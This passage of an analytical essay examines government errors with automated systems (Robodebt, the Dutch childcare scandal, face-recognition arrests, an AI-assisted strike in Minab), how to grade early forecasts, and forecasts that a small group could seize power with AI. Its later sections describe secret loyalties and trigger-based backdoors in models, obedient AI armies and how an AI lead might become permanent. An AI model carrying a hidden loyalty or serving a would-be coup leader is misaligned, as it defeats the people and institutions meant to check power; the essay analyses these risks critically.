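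According to *Accountability and justice*, the government raised about A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against some 433,000 people. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the Labor government that had ordered the inquiry, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

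The error was easy to explain, and people complained about it almost at once. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019. The inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether this was legal (The New Daily, 2023).

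Claimants who appealed to a tribunal often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* mentions numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. But the tribunal's lowest tier made these decisions and didn't publish them. The government generally accepted them rather than appeal and risk a more public defeat. So each successful challenge cancelled one person's debt and left the rule in place for everyone else. Several oversight bodies also looked into the scheme without stopping it, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the commission's report was damning about the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office.

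The scheme collapsed once a case reached the Federal Court, which ruled it unlawful in 2019. In 2020 the government agreed to a settlement of A$1.2 billion, mostly refunds and cancelled debts. The commission later heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, and it called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". In a sealed chapter, it also recommended investigations into politicians and officials. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the chapter came out nearly two and a half years later, after those investigations had ended.

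### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, mostly between 2005 and 2019. Parents received childcare benefits in advance and had to show later that they had paid their own share of the costs. If they couldn't account for a few hundred euros, the authority often demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. It also refused many of them a payment plan, on the grounds that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

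From 2013 the authority used a risk model to help choose which applications officials should check. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model gave applicants higher risk scores if they weren't Dutch nationals. The officials who reviewed high-scoring applications weren't told why the scores were high.

Parents who went to court kept losing, because until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court held that the law required full repayment. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of about 230 families. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, advised in a memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors didn't follow the advice. Two members of parliament and several journalists kept asking questions, and in December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented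 injustice". The government resigned a month later, and the state has since recognised well over 30,000 parents as victims.

The risk model caused only part of this. The most damaging rule came from officials and judges, who read the law in the harshest way, and human investigators had singled out some of the families. The model mainly affected who was subject to that rule.

### Arrests after face recognition matches

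In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours for stealing watches that someone else had taken. Facial recognition software had matched a blurry picture from a shop's camera to a photograph from Williams's driving licence, one of about 49 million photographs in a state database. By January 2025 the *Washington Post* had counted at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after such a match. The true number is probably higher, because police often don't disclose that they used the software.

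These searches have the same problem with false alarms. If software wrongly matches one innocent face in a million, a search of 49 million photographs still produces about 49 false matches. Police forces therefore usually tell officers to treat a match as a lead and look for other evidence. In Williams's case, police showed his photograph, along with five others, to a security contractor who had seen only the video. She picked him out, but the software had selected Williams because he looked like the man in the video, so her choice added almost no evidence. In 2024 Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a face recognition match alone.

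### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a United Nations mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The Pentagon still hadn't released its findings in late November, when *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gave a count of 156 dead, including 120 children.

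Most of the detail comes from officials who told Bloomberg about the Pentagon's internal review. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises their account:

- US databases had listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility for years, although by about 2017 walls and separate entrances cut the school off from the base next door.
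- An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database.
- The military fed the site into Maven, Palantir's targeting software, along with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.
- Some users expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory records, though it isn't clear why they thought it would.
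- The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and none of them reviewed the site before the missiles were in the air.

People who fear linked records should note that a link between two databases might have saved the school.

People still disagree about how far AI was to blame. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, relied on former military officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign. He argued that human analysts had made the mistake and that AI probably would not have, since a simple internet search could have turned up the school. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision.

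All of this could be consistent with what the officials told Bloomberg. The label was wrong before the site went into Maven, and a person probably approved the strike, but the staff may have checked less carefully because they trusted the software. Nobody outside the Pentagon can yet say whether they would have caught the error without Maven. Even the Pentagon may not always be able to tell, because when reporters asked about a different strike, the US military said it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI (Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026)).

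The speed of the campaign made mistakes harder to catch. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half, and more than 13,000 within 38 days. If 1% of the labels had been out of date (a made-up figure), about 130 targets would have been wrong.

### Whether errors weaken a ruler

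Some people conclude from failures like these that surveillance will keep the rulers who rely on it from knowing what is happening in their country. *Spirals of Delusion*, by Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace (*Foreign Affairs*, 2022), is the best-known version of this argument. All rulers need to know what is going wrong in their country. Democratic leaders learn this from newspapers, elections and protests, whether they want to or not. Dictators have less of this information because ordinary citizens, like officials, have reason to hide the truth.

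Farrell and his colleagues argued that AI could make this worse. A model trained on what frightened people say and do will reproduce the false picture they present. If the ruler acts on its predictions, people adjust their behaviour again, and that behaviour becomes the next training data. The ruler becomes more confident without being better informed. The argument is a good reply to Harari's suggestion that AI might remove the main weakness of dictatorships, but it isn't reassuring, because a deluded dictator may be more likely to start a disastrous war.

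Leaders of democracies can also fool themselves. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of their strikes with military victory. By July the military had reportedly hit most of the targets on its list, but Iran was still fighting in late November.

Solove draws a different conclusion about error. He has long argued that Orwell's *1984*, in which the state watches people to control them, is the wrong novel for understanding most problems with personal data. He prefers Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, in which officials arrest a man without telling him the charge and decide his fate in proceedings he can't understand. The court's information about him may well be nonsense, but such errors make the court more arbitrary without making it less powerful.

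Robodebt and the Dutch scandal resemble Kafka's fiction more than Orwell's. Both governments wrongly demanded money from huge numbers of people. Voters did not punish either government much. Australians re-elected theirs in May 2019, while Robodebt was still running, and Dutch prime minister Mark Rutte won an election two months after his government resigned.

Which conclusion is right depends largely on what rulers want the information for. They need roughly true beliefs to win a war or prevent a revolt, but not to frighten people. In 1937 the Soviet leadership gave the secret police regional arrest quotas, which the police met whether or not they found that many real enemies. A check that flags 111 innocent people for each plotter is nearly useless to police who must prove their cases in court, but it might suit police who don't have to.

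Imperfect systems also seem to help with more ordinary kinds of control. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local governments in China bought more face recognition technology after protests, and that these purchases seem to have reduced later unrest. This doesn't refute Farrell and his colleagues, since a government can stop people from protesting without learning why they wanted to.

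### Counting on AI to keep failing

The error rate of surveillance AI can fall, so its current failures are also a poor reason to dismiss concerns about what a government could do with it. Suppose better AI cuts the false alarm rate in the earlier example from 0.1% to 0.001%. With 2,500 plotters to find, false flags fall from 250,000 to 2,500, and the share of flags that are correct rises from 0.9% to 47%. The original list was too long to be useful, but a hundred officers could work through the new one in about ten weeks.

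Improvements on this scale do happen. The US standards agency, NIST, found that the best face recognition software failed to find a matching photograph in 4% of searches in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. Lermen and colleagues found that language models have also made it much easier to link online accounts. After the Minab strike, Palantir added features to Maven that check for inaccuracies human reviewers may have missed, and Torpey reports that these features have already caught some.

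AI still makes serious mistakes, though. In September 2026, Torpey described a recent episode in which a US special operations analyst received a false claim from a chatbot that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. US forces nearly boarded the ship.

A better model also can't fix every kind of error. Most of the citizens whom SAVE wrongly flagged had out-of-date records, and even a perfect match with an out-of-date record gives the wrong result. Robodebt's fault was its method of averaging income, which a perfect computer would still have carried out. A capable model might have noticed that the school in Minab had its own website, or warned that income averaging was illegal, but officials have to want this kind of help. Lawyers had already warned the Australian officials. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor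 that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features to prevent it, "so they don't get them".

People may also check a system's decisions less as the system improves. Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of cases and its reviewers catch four-fifths of the errors, so 1% of all cases end in an uncorrected mistake. An upgrade cuts the error rate to 2%, but the reviewers come to trust the system and catch only a fifth of the errors. Now 1.6% of cases end in an uncorrected mistake, even though the system makes fewer than half as many errors.

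## Telling a wrong forecast from an early one

If police software is useless today but works well in ten years, people who expected it to work will have been early. But anyone whose forecast has failed can claim that it was only early. When Leavitt noted that 1966 was not yet 1986, his defence was reasonable because he and Whisler had made a forecast about the 1980s. Someone who never gives a date can say "not yet" forever, since no amount of waiting proves that a thing will never happen.

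### How experts plead bad timing

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, compares forecasts collected from 284 political experts over about two decades with what happened. In a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he explained that when experts were 90% confident of something, it happened only about 70% of the time.

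Tetlock also went back to experts whose forecasts had failed, and found that they mostly kept their old views. Some said that the event had nearly happened, that nobody could have foreseen the shock that prevented it, or that it was safer to warn too much than too little. Others thought they were wrong only about the timing. For example, an expert who had expected Quebec to leave Canada within ten years could reply that it still might.

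Such a defence can be true, but if luck often makes good forecasts fail, it must also sometimes make bad ones come true. Tetlock was suspicious of the defence because experts whose forecasts had failed often claimed to have been almost right, while those whose forecasts had come true hardly ever admitted to having been almost wrong.

### Four tests for a premature forecast

A premature forecast names the right development and mechanism but dates it too early. Four questions help to tell one from a forecast that was simply wrong:

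1. Did the forecaster give a date?
2. Could people who disagree about everything else agree on whether the event has happened?
3. Did the mechanism that the forecaster named bring the event about?
4. Did the warning itself prevent the event?

A forecast is early if the event it predicts happens after the date it gave, so a forecast with no date can't be early. It may still be a useful warning, but anyone who counts a later event as a success for it must also count all the years in which nothing happened.

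The question about agreement rules out phrases like "a police state", because people disagree about when the term applies. Some would use it as soon as a new camera went up, and others only once mass arrests began. It is much easier to check whether a federal agency can look up a person by name and see their tax, health and police records.

The mechanism matters because a forecaster can be right by luck. If a predicted event happens for a reason other than the one the forecaster gave, it is weak evidence that they understood the subject and little reason to trust their next forecast.

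A forecast is self-defeating if people act on it and so prevent what it predicted. In the 1990s programmers warned that many computers would fail on January 1, 2000, because they stored years as two digits. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. The repairs may be why, but countries such as Italy and South Korea, which spent much less, also had few serious failures. Those countries may have benefited from software fixed elsewhere, but the warnings were probably exaggerated too.

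Anyone who claims that a warning prevented a disaster has to show that people acted because of the warning and that the disaster would have happened if they hadn't. The critics of the National Data Center can show that officials backed down after the hearings. It is harder to show that officials would otherwise have created a central file, because the plan had little support within the government.

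In 1968 Denmark set up a central population register and gave every resident a number, which agencies still use to connect their records. So a rich democracy without the American alarm built something quite like what Americans feared, which makes it more plausible that the alarm made a difference in the United States. But Denmark did not become a police state, which counts against the larger forecast.

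### What it costs to be early

A common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose that in 1966 a forecaster gives an 80% chance to some event by 1984, and it happens in 2000. By the deadline it hadn't happened, so the score is

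(0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

This is much worse than the score for answering 50%. The forecaster can protest that the event did happen in the end, so we should also ask how much probability the forecast left for such a long wait. If the chance was the same every year, call it *p*, then

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁸ = 0.8,

which makes *p* about 8.6%. The chance of still waiting after 34 years is (1 − *p*)³⁴, or about 4.8%. So a forecaster who claims to have been merely early is claiming that something happened to which the original forecast gave less than one chance in twenty.

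Suppose this forecaster had two rivals, one who thought the yearly chance was 2% and another who thought it was only 0.1%. The table compares the probability each of them would have assigned to what people saw in 1984, and then to the event first happening in 2000.

| Yearly chance | Nothing by 1984 | First happens in 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8.6% (the early forecaster) | 20% | 0.45% |
| 2% (expects it slowly) | 70% | 1.0% |
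| 0.1% (expects it hardly ever) | 98% | 0.10% |

In 1984 the sceptic looks best and the early forecaster worst. By 2000 the early forecaster does more than four times as well as the sceptic, but less than half as well as the person who expected the event to come slowly. Forecasting an event too early is therefore a mistake, though a smaller one than ruling it out.

A constant yearly chance is only an assumption. Someone might have had a good reason to think the event would happen either soon or much later, for instance because it depended on one election. But they needed to say so in 1966, because we can't distinguish an explanation first given after 1984 from an excuse.

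### Four old forecasts, scored

A single mark of right or wrong would hide most of what is interesting about the mainframe-era forecasts, so the table gives four of them separate scores for form (what the arrangement would look like), actor (who would run it or gain from it), mechanism (what would bring it about) and date.

| Forecast | Form | Actor | Mechanism | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
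| Central federal data bank (newspapers and congressmen, 1966) | Mostly wrong: agencies mainly linked separate files | Right: the federal government | Partly right: officials wanted efficiency, but didn't need one big machine | Early: some expected it by 1970, and large-scale matching began in 1977 |
| Dossier society (Westin's "record-control society", 1968) | Mostly right: detailed records of nearly everyone's life | Partly right: companies hold much of the data | Partly right: computing did get cheap, but people supplied much of the data themselves | Early by decades: Westin said 1975 |
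| Recentralised management (Leavitt and Whisler, 1958) | Partly right: some organisations lost middle managers and others gained them | Partly right: top managers gained mainly where they were already in control | Mostly wrong: better information at the top did not by itself move decisions there | No clear score: there was no general change to date |
| Computer utility (Greenberger, 1964) | Right: people rent computing from distant machines | Partly right: several companies, where Grosch's law implied one | Mostly wrong: Grosch's law had stopped favouring one big machine by then | Slightly early: Greenberger said 2000, and Amazon's service began in 2006 |

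These scores are judgements, and several could reasonably be higher or lower. Even so, none of the four is clearly a premature forecast in the strict sense.

Forecasts of a computer utility came closest to what happened in form and date, but many of them relied on Grosch's law. Shared computing came back for different reasons: fast networks and software that could divide one machine among many customers. So cloud computing doesn't show that the conclusions people drew from the law about monopoly or political power were right but early.

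Calling the forecast of a central data bank "early" is more misleading, because it implies that the data bank was only delayed, when officials had found another method that didn't need it.

The forecast of a dossier society is the one that was most plausibly early rather than wrong. Cameras now read number plates at tollgates, as Westin imagined, and the records are at least as detailed as those in his forecast. The main thing he left out was that customers would hand over their data willingly. Paul Armer's forecast about electronic payments included this, and it is probably the best example of a mainframe-era forecast with the right mechanism.

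### Westin and Baker look for the databanks

Westin checked on these fears before 1975. He and the sociologist Michael Baker led a three-year study for the National Academy of Sciences and published it as *Databanks in a Free Society* in 1972. Computers and Automation (1973) printed a summary.

Westin and Baker studied how computers had actually affected records about people. Their staff visited 55 organisations that were unusually advanced in their use of computers, and wrote detailed profiles of 14, including the FBI's crime information centre, the Bank of America, a credit bureau and the Mormon church. More than 1,500 organisations answered a postal survey. The advisers included Cornelius Gallagher and Arthur Miller, who had opposed the data center, and Richard Ruggles and Edgar Dunn, who had planned it.

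Critics had warned that computers would lead organisations to collect more intrusive facts, merge files that had been separate, and share them with new recipients. Westin and Baker found that this was not yet happening in the great majority of the places they visited:

- No organisation had achieved the "total" consolidation of its records on individuals that some had announced in the 1960s.
- Organisations had generally kept their old rules on what to collect and whom to share it with.
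- The most sensitive information was still on paper.
- Where people had been able to see and challenge their files before, they still could. Where they hadn't, computers made this neither better nor worse.

Computers had made records more complete and up to date and answers faster, and organisations that already exchanged data were exchanging much more of it. Westin and Baker partly blamed managers for the public's misunderstanding, because managers had boasted about what their systems could do.

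These findings are stronger because they come from the most advanced organisations, where computers should have been transforming records if they were doing so anywhere. However, visitors who ask permission see what their hosts agree to show them, so a study like this could easily miss a secret system such as the Army's.

A parallel Canadian study, the Department of Communications/Department of Justice's *Privacy and Computers* (1972), was prepared in close contact with Westin's team and found much the same about paper. About three-quarters of computerised files on people had manual files behind them, which generally held the more sensitive material. But the Canadians put more weight on the connections between organisations. No single organisation surprised them, but together the organisations formed "a network of information paths" that made personal data available to more users than most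 people probably supposed. Nobody had built a central file by 1972, but it was more useful to ask how easily information could travel, and that was already becoming easier.

Whether the old fears seem wrong depends heavily on when they are judged. In 1972 the evidence was against them, but dismissing the danger then would have been a mistake. Project Match began in 1977. By 1986 the Office of Technology Assessment saw a de facto national database emerging, and 40 years later states could send whole voter lists through SAVE.

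Westin and Baker expected no revolutionary new machines in the rest of the 1970s. They thought the most important change would be that organisations could share data more easily and cheaply, so they wanted clear legal limits on sharing and called the years from 1973 to 1978 critical. They also asked Congress to reconsider the spread of the Social Security number, which made linking files easier but wasn't essential for it. Their forecast was much better than the ones they were testing, because they specified a mechanism and a period, and Project Match fell within that period.

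Westin and Baker had a practical reason for correcting the exaggerations. They warned that people who believe they have already lost their privacy may surrender it "without a fight". Their finding that the worst had not yet happened was therefore also a reason to act. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems, whose 1973 report influenced the Privacy Act, came to a similar view. Most of its members probably felt no urgency when they first met in 1972, but they changed their minds as they heard more than 100 witnesses. They had also read Westin and Baker, whose evidence that the worst had not happened evidently didn't stop them from wanting a law.

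### Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow

Recent forecasts about AI have usually made the opposite mistake, expecting progress too late. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were generally slightly too optimistic. When they predicted something within six months, it tended to take between six and 18.

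Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most and still too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. If the solution counts, that forecast has a Brier score of

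(0.07 − 1)² ≈ 0.86,

which is worse than the 0.64 of the imaginary forecaster who was 16 years early. A forecast that something won't happen soon is as much a forecast as any other, and Todd deserves credit for publishing his.

Todd's revenue comparison is easier to check than some of his others, but it still depends on what counts as revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had passed $100 billion by July. Axios later reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) that a widely quoted figure for OpenAI had included the full value of sales through partners.

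Whether a forecast counts as wrong or merely early also depends on who grades it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that applies deadlines strictly, had settled five predictions by August and marked four as missed. One of the four was a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports that the company reached that level in September 2026. The forecast was therefore about a year early if Amodei meant code at companies like his own, but it may still be wrong if he meant all code everywhere. Todd's rule of thumb would count a forecast that was a year early as fairly good, while the Ledger counts it as a failure. Either rule is fair if the grader applies it to everyone.

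### Four gradings of "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. It does unusually well on the first two tests because it gives dates and many numbers that anyone can check.

AI 2027 added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been its forecasters' single most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later. If someone gives 20% to 2027 and smaller chances to each of many later years, for example, 2027 is the most likely year even though the event will probably happen after it. So 2027 passing without the event would count against the forecast, but less than the title suggests.

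The project's members have graded their own predictions several times. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast each quantity was moving relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 0.65, which they later raised to about 0.75. The pace varied widely between quantities. They had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

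The scenario appeared in April 2025, so an event it predicts for September 2027 should take 29 months. At 0.65 of the scenario's pace, the event would take about 45 months (29 / 0.65) and arrive around the end of 2028. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead revised the pace to between 0.7 and 0.9 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. At 0.9, the same event would arrive in December 2027.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) then used an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI itself caused most of the increase. If that was right, AI was already speeding up AI research by the amount projected in the scenario for five months later. Within nine months, the assessment of one forecast had changed from clearly too fast to slightly too slow.

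This last result is the most relevant to the mechanism, because the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. It is also the least certain, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The forecasters' own model predicted it badly, as less than three months earlier even its most aggressive version had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November below 4%.

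The forecasters graded themselves, which calls for some caution, but they published their numbers and have moved their dates both earlier and later. In April 2026, for example, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasters also deal sensibly with self-defeating forecasts. Their November dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much, and they urge companies to slow it down. If companies listen, the forecast will count as neither right nor wrong, which isn't an excuse because the forecasters stated the condition in advance.

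### Why fast progress doesn't confirm forecasts about power

These gradings cover test scores, revenue, computing and the speed of research, but not who controls AI or what they can do with it. Someone who expected AI to improve quickly and also to concentrate power has so far been right about the improvement, and may feel that the prediction about power has become more credible too.

Rapid AI progress has made a permanent concentration of power more likely, but only to a limited extent. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will do nearly all office work by 2030 and, if it does, a 30% chance that a few people will gain control that nobody can reverse. The chance of both is 15%. If rapid progress raises the 50% to 90%, the chance of both rises to 27%. The 30% stays the same, because a better score on a mathematics test isn't evidence about whether courts, armies and voters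 will give way. For a sceptic who puts the 30% at 1% instead, the chance of both would rise from 0.5% to 0.9%. The two would still disagree by a factor of 30, because faster progress doesn't change the estimate they disagree about.

The mainframe era is an example of this gap. Forecasters correctly expected computing to become vastly cheaper, but they were often wrong about who would hold power as a result. Economic effects can also lag behind capability. Todd notes that AI has not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment, which is what he and most other forecasters had expected.

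People who expect no concentration of power can also say "not yet". They can always answer that institutions have coped so far, as someone could have in 1972. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, suggest a way to make such excuses harder for both sides. Rival schools would negotiate bets in advance, agree how much each result should change their minds, and keep a public scorecard of whether they honour those terms. On AI and power, they might give probabilities that by 2030 a national leader who uses AI for policing will ignore a final court ruling against that use, or that an army will replace most of the officers who could refuse an order. The two sides would probably argue at length about the wording, but it is better to do that before the deadline.

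## Forecasts that a small group will seize power with AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, the most detailed forecast about AI and political power, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that one person or a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. A central part of their forecast is that AI armies could replace the officers who might otherwise refuse an order. The AI they have in mind would beat the best human experts at skills like designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and could control robots good enough to replace soldiers. They think such AI could plausibly exist within five or ten years. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

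Their argument starts from the premise that even dictators need many people to cooperate, and that those people can refuse. They describe three ways in which AI could weaken this check:

1. **Singular loyalty.** AI systems replace soldiers, officials or employees, and openly obey one leader.
2. **Secret loyalty.** A model seems to serve whoever uses it but covertly serves someone else.
3. **Exclusive access.** A few people have much better AI than everyone else, so nobody can keep them in check.

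Any of these could make a coup more likely, and together they would be worse. For example, an executive whose AI engineers obey only him could order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next model.

### People who can refuse

Davidson and colleagues give the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973 as one example of refusal. President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals helped cause such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor. He resigned within a year. If the officials had been AI systems that obeyed him, the public would have had no such warning.

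A coup doesn't always need many soldiers. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, mentions that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and that ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Small groups like these succeed when the rest of the army stays out of it. In mature democracies soldiers hardly ever take part in coups, so an army of obedient machines would make the most difference there.

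Nobody would have to plan a coup to create such an army. In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a country hurries to buy military robots because it fears a rival. The head of state insists that they follow his orders, since he is commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to obey both him and the law, but don't settle which takes priority. The robots might work well for years, until he gives an illegal order.

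AI could also provide a very large number of workers. Davidson and colleagues expect the biggest AI company to be able to perform about 10²³ operations a second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI is as efficient as a brain, the company could run between a million (10²³ / 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ / 10¹³) copies of a human-level worker. This range spans a factor of 10,000 because so little is known about how much computation the brain does. But even a million workers who never sleep would be a large staff for a small group trying to seize power.

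### Hidden loyalties

Researchers have already trained models to behave normally until they see a trigger. A secret loyalty, as Davidson and colleagues use the term, would be much harder to create, because the model would have to pursue someone's interests in situations its developers had not foreseen. Davidson and colleagues conceded in 2025 that deceptive models were still basic and easy to discover, and that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing.

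They expect this to become easier once AI does most of the work of building AI. A chief executive could then have AI systems insert the loyalty, and few people would be in a position to notice. Each generation of models would help build the next and could pass the loyalty on, until models that carried it were used in government offices and weapons. Part of this is already happening, since Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026. But Anthropic's engineers still review that code, which is very different from having nobody review it.

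Detection may also improve. Auditors can test a model on a huge range of requests, examine its internal workings and search its training data for signs of tampering. They could still fail if the company gives them too little access, or if its own AI is much better than theirs. Secret loyalty has the weakest evidence of the three risk factors, because experiments have demonstrated hidden behaviour in individual models but not a loyalty that survives several generations of models.

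### A lead of a few months

Open-weight models have mostly trailed the best models by a year or less, which counts against the idea that a few people will have exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that followers can catch up cheaply, thieves may copy models, and profits may attract new developers. But they think these pressures are weaker than those from rising costs, government plans to merge AI projects, and AI that speeds up its own development.

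The last of these could make a short lead much more valuable. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI can do all AI research, better software alone will bring as much progress as three years do now. That would be nine times the current pace. A competitor four months behind would then have models as outdated as three-year-old models are today.

But the competitor might begin the same rapid progress four months later. The leader would have to either find a way to stay ahead or seize power quickly, which is hard if it has to build the robots first. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the leader could stay ahead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or sabotaging their work. Each step takes time or risks exposure, and lobbying needs help from the government.

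A chief executive might also have much better AI than his employees. Companies have good reasons to restrict access to models that are dangerous if misused, but an executive could demand an exemption. If AI had replaced most of the researchers, few people would know what the models could do.

### When a lead might become permanent

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse say they think AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, and that a country or company in the lead could turn a "temporary advantage into permanent dominance". It might buy up scarce minerals and the best sites for power stations, fill the high seas or space with solar farms, file huge numbers of patents, or shape regulations in its favor.

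They use a simple model to show how a small lead could grow. If two economies grow at the same constant rate and one is a year ahead, it always stays the same number of times larger. But suppose growth itself keeps speeding up, so that an economy's size at time *t* is e^(*t*²), and the leader is one unit of time ahead. The leader is then larger by a factor of

e^((*t*+1)²) / e^(*t*²) = e^(2*t*+1).

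This is about 20 when *t* = 1 and about 150 when *t* = 2. The two economies follow the same path, and the gap widens only because one started earlier.

The model leaves out two things that normally help followers. They can copy the leader, which is easier than inventing everything themselves, and growth eventually slows. If both economies approach the same physical limit, the follower catches up. The best reply is that by then the leader may own the resources that set the limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Russia, which had better military technology than many of its neighbours and grew 50-fold in area between the mid-1500s and 1900. Russia still has most of that land, so a temporary lead can have very long effects. But its system of government collapsed in 1917 and again in 1991, which shows that a country can keep the territory it seized long after the regime that seized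 it has fallen.

### Do these forecasts repeat the five mistakes?

The table gives a verdict on each text for each of the five mistakes in the mainframe-era forecasts.

| Mistake | Davidson and colleagues | 80,000 Hours | MacAskill and Moorhouse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inferring who holds power from how computers are built | Avoided | Avoided in the forecast, partly repeated in a remedy | Avoided in the forecast, partly repeated in a remedy |
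| Watching for a single central file | Not applicable | Not applicable | Avoided |
| Expecting the state to take data by compulsion | Not applicable | Avoided | Not applicable |
| Treating an early policy victory as permanent | Partly repeated | Avoided | Partly repeated |
| Assuming that systems work as designed | Partly repeated | Avoided | Partly repeated |

**Hardware.** 80,000 Hours almost explicitly rejects the inference from centralized hardware to centralized power: "just having really good AI doesn't automatically put you in charge of key institutions". All three texts name a further mechanism, such as a leader no longer needing soldiers. But some of the proposed remedies still rely on the old inference. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States "to distribute the power to run AI systems amongst more actors", and MacAskill and Moorhouse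 want to spread data centres and chip suppliers across democratic countries. This would help if the host governments could take control of the machines in an emergency. It would help much less if one American company owned them all and could switch them off from California. Davidson and colleagues mention something similar, but they put far more weight on who can approve or veto a decision.

**Central files.** Personal records play little part in these forecasts. MacAskill and Moorhouse do expect AI to help governments "process vast amounts of data in order to identify dissenters", but this does not require the data to be in one place.

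80,000 Hours avoids the mistake of considering only what the state takes by force. It warns that people may come to rely on AI systems whose advice is "subtly biased in favour of the companies that built them". People would accept this influence because the advice was useful, much as they hand over data for convenience.

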